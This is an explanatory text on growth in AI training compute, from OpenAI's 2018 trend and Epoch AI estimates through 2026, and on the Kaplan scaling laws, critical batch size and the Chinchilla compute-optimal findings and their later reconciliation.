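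Including AlphaGo Zero makes OpenAI's trend line steeper, and measuring from AlphaGo Zero makes later growth look slower. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on training runs that set a new record for compute. From 2016 to 2022, the record doubled every 8.5 months. When they left out AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master, more of the later runs counted as records, and the doubling time fell to 7.5 months.

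They still preferred to treat the large-scale systems as a separate trend, because the compute used to train ordinary systems kept growing much as before. They weren't confident in the division, because they had first picked out the large systems by eye and then chosen a cut-off to match. Other reasonable cut-offs gave similar doubling times for the large systems, between 10 and 12 months from 2016 to 2022.

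Several things could have slowed the largest projects. Chips were scarce, and in 2021 GPUs sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price. Models had also grown too big for one chip, and splitting them efficiently across many is hard. Sevilla and colleagues thought that budgets might also have reached a limit, or that companies might have trained larger models without announcing them.

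AlphaGo Zero's place on the graph also depends on what counts as training. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) used the program as a test case for the EU's rules on training compute. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move in its games against itself, and about 10¹¹ to train the network on that move. Playing the games therefore took over 500 times as much compute as training the network on them. The JRC would count both, because the games reflected the network's abilities at the time and would be of little use for training another model.

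Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 7.5 petaflop/s-days, roughly 250 times below the figure Carey used. The gap suggests that the new number leaves out the computing used for the self-play games. From that lower figure, a 3.4-month doubling gives about 4,200 petaflop/s-days for May 2020, close to GPT-3. This match doesn't show that the trend continued, because OpenAI needed the larger figure to get a doubling time as short as 3.4 months. There is still a pause under the new count, but in different years. On Epoch AI's list, the record for training compute rose by only about a third between September 2016 and August 2019, from 6.6 × 10²¹ to 8.7 × 10²¹ operations, then about 36-fold in the nine months to GPT-3.

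### Frontier training runs up to 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months or so. For a broader set of 428 notable systems since 2010, Epoch AI finds that compute grew about 4.4- to 4.7-fold a year. These results are close to the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022, but the two groups share people and data, so their estimates aren't independent.

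The table compares the training compute of three landmark models, in petaflop/s-days, with what a 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero would give. The AlphaGo Zero figure uses OpenAI's original counting method.

| Model | Date | Estimated compute | Projected compute | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | 1.0 million | 280 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 240,000 | 1.1 billion | 4,400 times |
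| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.8 million | 320 billion | 55,000 times |

Small differences in doubling time compound, so the error from extending the 3.4-month trend grows over time. Training compute rose about a billionfold from AlexNet to Grok 4, which is 30 doublings in just under 13 years, or one every 5.1 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced 45 doublings over the same period.

Estimates for individual models have become much less certain since 2018, when OpenAI could check most of its figures with the people who built the systems. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, classes the GPT-4 figure as speculative, so the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. Using that figure, compute doubled every 5.5 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The doubling time would be about three months at the top of the range for GPT-4 and about two and a half years at the bottom.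 A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to such errors, provided that the estimates aren't all too high or all too low.

The evidence is weakest for the most recent runs. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays a *New York Times* estimate of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice Grok 4's compute. Growth in the largest training runs may have slowed since mid-2025, or a larger run may have gone unreported.

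The same newspaper figures show how easily a choice of endpoints can mislead. They put GPT-1, from 2018, at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the compute used for OpenAI's GPT series grew about 50-million-fold in eight years, doubling a little faster than every four months. Much of that growth, though similar to the old trend, was catching up with larger models, since GPT-1 used roughly a nine-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute by OpenAI's count.

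The most capable models also don't necessarily use the most training compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and often considerably less. A commenter replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the company's largest could have used more. Even so, some of the most capable models of 2026 had used less compute than Grok 3 did a year earlier. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, called on AI companies to publish the training compute of every model, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

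Costs have risen more slowly than on the 2018 trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of a final training run rose about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. Epoch AI now estimates that this cost rises 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. Dividing fivefold annual growth in compute by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold, close to Epoch AI's estimate. At 3.5-fold a year, spending still rises tenfold in less than two years. Carey's argument therefore also applies to the slower trend, but with later dates.

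### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI also publishes figures on the supply of computing hardware, which news reports can easily confuse with the growth of training runs. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the total computing power available from AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the growth of the largest single data centre.

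| Quantity | Since | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier language-model training runs | 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 |

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if developers take a larger share of the chips or use them for longer, but both have limits. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that, a developer would probably do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would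 fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, a doubling every six and a half months.

Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and more are available for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share could become much larger within a few years. After that, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production. For developers to keep up the present pace, chip production would have to grow faster, and it already absorbs close to $1 trillion a year.

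## What the 2020 scaling laws found

OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted the compute used to train the largest models but did not measure how it affected their performance. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and eight other OpenAI researchers published that measurement for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grew. One of them, Dario Amodei, had co-written the 2018 analysis.

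### The experiment

The models learned to predict the next token on web pages from WebText2, a collection that OpenAI had built by following links on the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI kept a link only if it had at least three "karma" points from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. The collection contained 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. The researchers measured the loss on 660 million tokens kept out of training, so a model could not improve its score by memorising its training text.

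The researchers varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the amount of training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied network shape, passage length and the number of tokens per update, but kept most other things the same. Nearly all the models were transformers. A standard run made 250,000 updates, each based on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full collection.

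Networks with the same number of parameters can have a few wide layers or many narrow ones, but this choice had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. Kaplan and colleagues could therefore describe a model's size by a single number, its parameter count N. They left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers that the network can process. When they included these, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well, and the trend was less clear.

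They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text outside the training data. The loss on this text was slightly higher than on WebText2, which was made up of pages that Reddit users liked, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Kaplan and colleagues needed a quick way to estimate the compute of each run. The rule from the house-price network also works for a transformer with N parameters: 2N operations to make a prediction and about 4N to work backwards, or 6N per token. A run that processes D tokens therefore takes:

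C ≈ 6 × N × D

If the model trains on the same text twice, both passes count towards D. The formula does not suit networks such as DQN, which apply the same parameters at many positions in each image.

Training the largest model in the study for the standard length would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 14 petaflop/s-days. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later, took about 270 times as much compute.

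The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the earlier ones in the passage. By the researchers' formula, attention adds about n/(12d) times the arithmetic included in the estimate, where n is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the width of the network. For a network with a width of 1,600, attention adds about 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, but almost seven times the included arithmetic with passages of 128,000 tokens.

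In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) checked the rule by fitting curves to the same models with a more exact count. This did not visibly change the curves, but they too warned that the rule may fail for very long passages.

### Three power laws

Each of the three laws describes how the loss falls when only one resource is scarce. In these formulas N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days:

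Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Data: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The large constants depend on how the researchers cut text into tokens, and have no deeper meaning.

| Scarce resource | Conditions | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Plenty of data; training continues until the loss levels off | 16% | 9,000-fold |
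| Data | A large model; training stops when the test loss stops falling | 20% | 1,500-fold |
| Compute | Plenty of data; the best model size for the budget; small batches | 11% | 1 million-fold |

Each law depends on its conditions. A large model trained on too little text starts to overfit, meaning it learns quirks of its training data that do not help with new text. Adding parameters then stops lowering the loss. Similarly, a small model eventually gains nothing from more text.

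Each training run gave Kaplan and colleagues loss measurements at many amounts of compute, up to the run's total. To find the compute law, they picked the model with the lowest loss at each amount. These losses followed a power law with an exponent of 0.057, which fell to 0.050 after they corrected for batch sizes that were not the most efficient. As a check, they calculated the exponent from separate fits for model size, training steps and batch size, and got 0.052 to 0.054.

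Compute has the smallest exponent because additional compute must be divided between training a larger model and training on more text. Later work corrected the rule that Kaplan and colleagues gave for this division.

### The same pattern at Baidu

Two years earlier, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu had found power laws in several kinds of AI. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained some of the best models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of the available data, each about twice as large as the last. They looked for the best model size for each subset. The work took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many chips.

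| Task | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 9-fold |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10-fold |
| Translation | 0.128 | 220-fold |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 1,600-fold |
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 36,000-fold |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the gap between images and words is very large. Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5, which would halve the error with four times the data, or 1, which would halve it with twice the data. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the real exponents were much smaller. They had to measure the exponent for each task, and nobody could assume a new task would improve as quickly as image recognition.

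They also found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The curves are so shallow that matching even a small drop in loss by adding data takes much more data. For example, changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments, lowered the loss of their character models by about 5%. With an exponent of 0.094, achieving the same gain by adding text would have taken about 70% more of it.

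Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that the Baidu team had used. The two did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but the LSTMs did worse on later ones.

The Baidu team plotted error against data and noted that such curves could help developers project how much compute they would need. Kaplan and colleagues directly measured how error changed with compute, which made it possible to combine their results with OpenAI's 2018 trend.

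### What the compute law implies

The formula predicts that a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.891. The predicted loss is 2.37 at 10 petaflop/s-days and 2.11 at 100, which means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 9% to 12%. The formula doesn't show whether such a gain makes a model noticeably more capable.

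Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about 1.05 million times. At the 2018 pace of one doubling every 3.4 months, those 20 doublings would take 68 months, or a little under six years. Together, the two OpenAI results suggested that a very shallow curve could still bring rapid progress if compute kept growing at that rate.

The table shows how much the outlook depends on the pace.

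| Growth in compute | Doubling time (months) | Fall in loss per year | Time to halve the loss (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend | 3.4 | 11.5% | 5.7 |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 | 7.7% | 8.7 |
| Record-setting runs, 2016 to 2022 | 8.5 | 4.8% | 14 |
| Moore's law | 24 | 1.7% | 40 |

Slower growth gives chips more time to become cheaper. If compute per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the cost of a run by about 110,000 at the 2018 pace and by about 34,000 at the 5.2-month pace. Either increase would make most runs unaffordable. A $1 million run, for example, would grow into one that cost $110 billion at the 2018 pace or $34 billion at the slower one.

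Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* noted that growth in training compute had slowed while companies continued to build data centres. It suggested that the spare capacity could allow training runs to grow quickly again.

Small changes in the exponent change these results a lot. With the uncorrected value of 0.057, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute instead of a million, and with 0.054 it takes about 380,000 times. All three values come from the same experiment, and their lines would look almost parallel on a graph.

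### How many chips can share a run

A batch is the set of examples that a model processes before each update. The compute law assumes small batches, which use the least compute but make training slow. Larger batches speed up training by letting more chips work at once. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked out how large a batch can usefully be.

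Each update uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset, because examples differ. Averaging over a larger batch of examples reduces the noise. While the batch is small, doubling it makes each update almost twice as useful. Once the average is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the computation per update but improves the update very little.

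McCandlish and colleagues described this trade-off with a formula. S is the number of updates needed to reach a given loss, and E is the number of examples processed along the way. S_min and E_min are the lowest possible values of each:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. Suppose that a model needs at least 1,000 updates and at least 1 million examples, so that its critical batch size is 1,000:

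| Batch size | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

If each chip handles ten examples at a time, a batch of 100 uses 10 chips. Moving from 10 chips to 100 makes training 5.5 times faster and uses 1.8 times the compute. Moving from 100 to 1,000 makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times the compute. Adding chips beyond that barely shortens the run.

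Finding the critical batch size by trial and error requires many training runs, so McCandlish and colleagues looked for a statistic that could predict it from one run. They used the gradient noise scale, which in its simple form is the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. They compared its predictions with measurements on tasks of very different difficulty. The figures are averages over a training run.

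| Task | Predicted batch size | Measured critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 900 images | 200 images |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 30,000 images | 15,000 images |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 150,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Atari games | 1,000–20,000 frames | 400–8,000 frames |
| Dota 2, one against one | 300,000 frames | 3 million frames |
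| Dota 2, five against five | 24 million frames | more than 8 million frames |

The noise scale gives the right order of magnitude for the useful batch size at best, and for the one-against-one version of Dota it was ten times too low. The last measurement is only a lower bound, because the team lacked the resources for the necessary experiments and reported the batch size it was already using. Even so, the useful batch size clearly grows with the difficulty of the task. It also grows during training, often tenfold or more, because a model learns the obvious patterns first and then needs more examples to learn the subtle ones.

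In OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), the three researchers connected this to the 2018 trend. They expected harder tasks and more powerful models to allow larger batches, and called this "a key driver for the continued fast exponential growth in training compute". The evidence supports the narrower claim that a shortage of parallel work was unlikely to stop the growth soon. Developers still needed money and chips, and growth in the largest training runs slowed anyway.

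Kaplan and colleagues found that the theory also worked for transformers. The critical batch size depended on the loss and not directly on the size of the model, and it doubled with every 13% fall in loss. For their largest models it reached 1 to 2 million tokens. When they increased compute tenfold and allocated it as they considered most efficient, the number of updates rose by only about 7%. The rest of the increase went into larger models and larger batches, both of which can be split across many chips.

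A training run at the critical batch size uses twice the compute that the law assumes. A developer with a fixed compute budget who trains this way ends up with a loss about 3.5% higher than the law gives. This small increase is worth accepting to finish training in a reasonable time.

Batch size may still limit much larger runs. Batches cannot usefully grow without end, so delays inside and between chips restrict how much computation a run of limited length can do. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates this limit at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations with current hardware arrangements. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, so even the lower figure is about 6,000 times larger.

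### Where the laws must break down

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their curves were levelling off, but they knew that the curves could not continue forever. A simple power law keeps falling towards zero, but some text is impossible to predict, so the loss must level off above zero. A model can learn that a name will probably follow "my neighbour is called", but it cannot know which name. The average loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters, data and compute is called the irreducible loss. For a series of fair coin tosses, it is 0.69, because no model can do better than give each side a probability of 50%.

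The researchers also found that two of their laws would eventually contradict each other. Under their rule for using compute efficiently, the amount of training text less than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The data law gives the lowest loss a model can reach with that much text. As compute grows, this limit falls more slowly than the loss given by the compute law, so the two curves must cross. Beyond that point, the compute law gives a lower loss than the data law allows.

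"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that the curves would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a model of 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens of text and a loss of about 1.7. It warns that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Two sets of fitted values in the paper give crossing points that differ by nearly that much. The main text puts the data needed for a run of one petaflop/s-day at 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens, and the fitted values given with that figure put the crossing at about 106,000 petaflop/s-days. A table in the appendix puts the data needed at 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens, and its fitted values put the crossing at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days.

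Training runs soon reached this region. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 240,000. The 2020 formula could no longer be relied on to predict the loss of the largest models. Progress could still continue past the crossing, because the contradiction depends on the amount of text growing slowly, and developers later chose to use much more of it.

Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the irreducible loss of their text might be roughly 1.7. If so, nobody could halve the loss of their best models, because the compute law gives a loss of 2.37 for a run of 10 petaflop/s-days, and half of that is below 1.2. A millionfold increase in compute could halve the loss from 4.7 to 2.37, within the range they measured, but another millionfold increase would not halve it again. They pointed out that near the floor, the remaining distance to it would be a better measure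 of progress than the loss itself, and that a small reduction in that distance might improve quality a lot.

Later OpenAI work, which extended the laws to images and other data, added a constant to the formula for the irreducible loss. OpenAI used this version for GPT-4:

L = a × C^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers fitted the curve to smaller models, some of which used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made their prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from it. The final loss, measured on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

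This prediction is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted to old results, because the developers could not adjust it afterwards. But it is only one prediction, for one kind of text. OpenAI had also spent much of the project developing training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, so its success does not show that the loss of every developer's models will follow a curve.

### Extrapolating a fitted curve

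Curves that match almost exactly within the measured range can diverge outside it. The table compares the 2020 compute law with an invented curve, L = 0.5 + 2.14 × C^(−0.058), which has an irreducible loss of 0.5.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 2020 law | Curve with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.75 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.49 | 1.60 |
| 10 million | 1.19 | 1.34 |

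The first three rows span eight orders of magnitude, as did the study's compute measurements. Over that range the curves differ by at most about 0.06. Kaplan and colleagues saw the loss of one small model vary by about 0.05 between runs, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart with experiments like theirs. At 10 million petaflop/s-days the gap is 0.15, and the 2020 law predicts a loss of 1.34 with less than a tenth of the compute that the other curve requires. If the other curve is right, an investor who relied on the 2020 law would underestimate the cost of reaching that loss more than tenfold.

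A theory of why the loss follows a power law would help researchers choose between such curves. Kaplan and colleagues did not have one, and said this made it difficult to know when to trust their scaling laws. Their fits were poor for the smallest datasets, and they thought they might have missed a training setting that affects how models scale.

Li and colleagues found that these problems were widespread. Of the 51 papers in their survey, 45 fitted a formula, but only 28 described how they had fitted it and only 19 provided their analysis code. Most did not meaningfully test their formula, and only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. The researchers found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a curve can safely be extended.

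They then fitted curves to three sets of training results, including results from their own models, changing one decision at a time. Leaving out the largest models greatly changed the predicted best balance between model size and data. So did using one learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each update) for all models instead of finding the best rate for each. The starting values for the fitting procedure could also change the prediction, because the procedure sometimes stopped at a solution that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

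Li and colleagues got especially poor results with the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used for the joint effect of model size and data. Whatever they tried, their fits implied that the best amount of training data was a single token. They thought this was partly because the 2020 paper left out many details of its training and fitting. Many other groups have reproduced, in some form, the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with scale, but this failure makes the exact exponents from 2020 a weak basis for calculations over a millionfold range.

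A curve also applies only to the kind of training that produced it. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for how a model's size and the amount of training text from a fixed source affect its loss on similar text. People have since used "scaling" to refer to better data, training by trial and error, and longer reasoning before an answer, where the evidence for precise laws is weaker. The essay adds that larger models do not improve automatically, because the loss can level off long before any limit set by the data if the network becomes unstable or the optimiser stops making progress.

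People planning to build computers did not always share this caution. A presentation to chip designers at the conference Hot Chips (2024) called the returns to scale "predictable and extrapolative", with three exclamation marks, and used them in a "bull case" for AI compute. The GPT-4 prediction supports that description for the loss of a developer's next model, across increases in compute of up to 10,000 times. Halving the loss under the 2020 law takes about a million times as much compute, and a data centre built for that purpose would depend on a part of the curve that nobody had measured when OpenAI published the law.

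## How to divide compute between a larger model and more text

The 2020 compute law assumes that the developer has chosen the best model size for the budget. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model twice as large can train on only half as much text for the same compute. With 100 petaflop/s-days, a developer could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.44 trillion tokens, one with 10 billion on 144 billion tokens, or one with 100 billion on 14.4 billion tokens. The lowest loss lies somewhere between the extremes, because the smallest model has too few parameters to make full use of so much text and the largest stops training long before it has learned what it could.

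### OpenAI's rule and GPT-3

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) and train it on about 1.9 times as much text (10^0.27). The researchers suggested that model size may matter more than the amount of data. In their experiments, large models needed fewer tokens than small ones to reach the same loss, so it seemed efficient to train a very large model and stop early.

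GPT-3 was the first large test of these ideas. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) credits Kaplan and McCandlish with using the scaling laws to help decide the model's size and how much text to train it on. OpenAI trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, had 355 million parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. A small version of GPT-3 used about the same compute, roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, but had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

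The full GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 × 10⁹ parameters × 300 × 10⁹ tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI did not follow its own rule exactly. By the constants from the 2020 study, a run of this size at the critical batch size should have trained a little over 300 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens.

Brown and colleagues compared models of many sizes, up to the full GPT-3, and found that loss followed the 2020 power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This was good evidence that compute lowers loss predictably, but it didn't test whether OpenAI had divided the compute well, because all eight main models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. To test that, OpenAI would have needed a second model with GPT-3's compute but fewer parameters and more text.

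DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was again trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae and colleagues (2021) plotted loss against model size and found an approximately straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher's loss was noticeably off the line on many kinds of text. They thought either Gopher had trained on too little text or the power law was failing at that size.

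### DeepMind's three methods

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revisited how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways.

First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they noted the model size that reached the lowest loss.

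For the second method, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one. For each budget, plotting the final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve whose lowest point marked the best size.

Finally, they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters N, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens D. At the best division, moving a little compute between parameters and tokens does not lower the loss, which happens when α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

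| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The rules move apart quickly as budgets grow. The last column uses an exponent of exactly 0.5.

| Increase in compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Parameters and tokens, 2022 rule |
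|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold each |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold each |
| 1 million-fold | 24,000-fold | 42-fold | 1,000-fold each |

The 2022 result comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so GPT-3's compute budget would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. To follow the 2022 result at that size, OpenAI would have needed 12 to 14 times the compute and about 4 trillion tokens.

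### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. The three methods put the best model size for that amount of compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion, a quarter of Gopher's size, and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
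|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (harder reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, but DeepMind gave this less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took about a quarter of the compute to run.

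The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a different optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of text. The two models were the only comparable runs at that scale, so most of the evidence for the exact ratio comes from smaller models. Among those, the best model size seemed to grow a little more slowly at the largest compute budgets, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that they might still be overestimating how large models should be.

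### Why the studies disagreed

DeepMind suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run to reduce the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. A loss measured partway through was therefore higher than the model would have reached with a schedule that ended at that point, which made short runs look worse than they were. Two later studies found that the schedule explained little of the disagreement.

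Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. In a large model these hardly matter, but they make up much of a small one. Pearce and Song's formula for the DeepMind models gives the following sizes:

| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
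| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.55 billion | 3% |

From the first row to the third, the parameter count without embeddings rises 100-fold, but the full count rises only about 21-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. Pearce and Song used the DeepMind formula to simulate training for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, then counted parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants, although the same formula gives about 0.5 for large models. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with the full count and 0.74 without embeddings.

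Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the disagreement with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They began with a close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 method and fixed one problem at a time. Their starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 to allow for inefficient batch sizes.

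| Step | Exponent for parameters (OpenWebText2) | Exponent for parameters (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's result into a probability for every possible token. A compute count that omits this layer misses about 10% of the computation in the largest models and 90% in the smallest. The warmup is an opening period in which the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to get through the warmup, so the best amount of text seemed to start high and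 grow slowly as models got larger. The batch size was also too large for small models, which made only a few hundred updates.

The learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind had suspected as the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The last step used no learning-rate decay and still produced the 2022 rule. The two explanations weigh the causes differently, but both trace the mistake to small models. OpenAI had extrapolated a trend that came partly from embeddings and training settings whose effects fade as models grow.

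### An error in Chinchilla's third method

DeepMind's analysis also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that one of its three methods, a fitted formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two agreed with the 20 that DeepMind used. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

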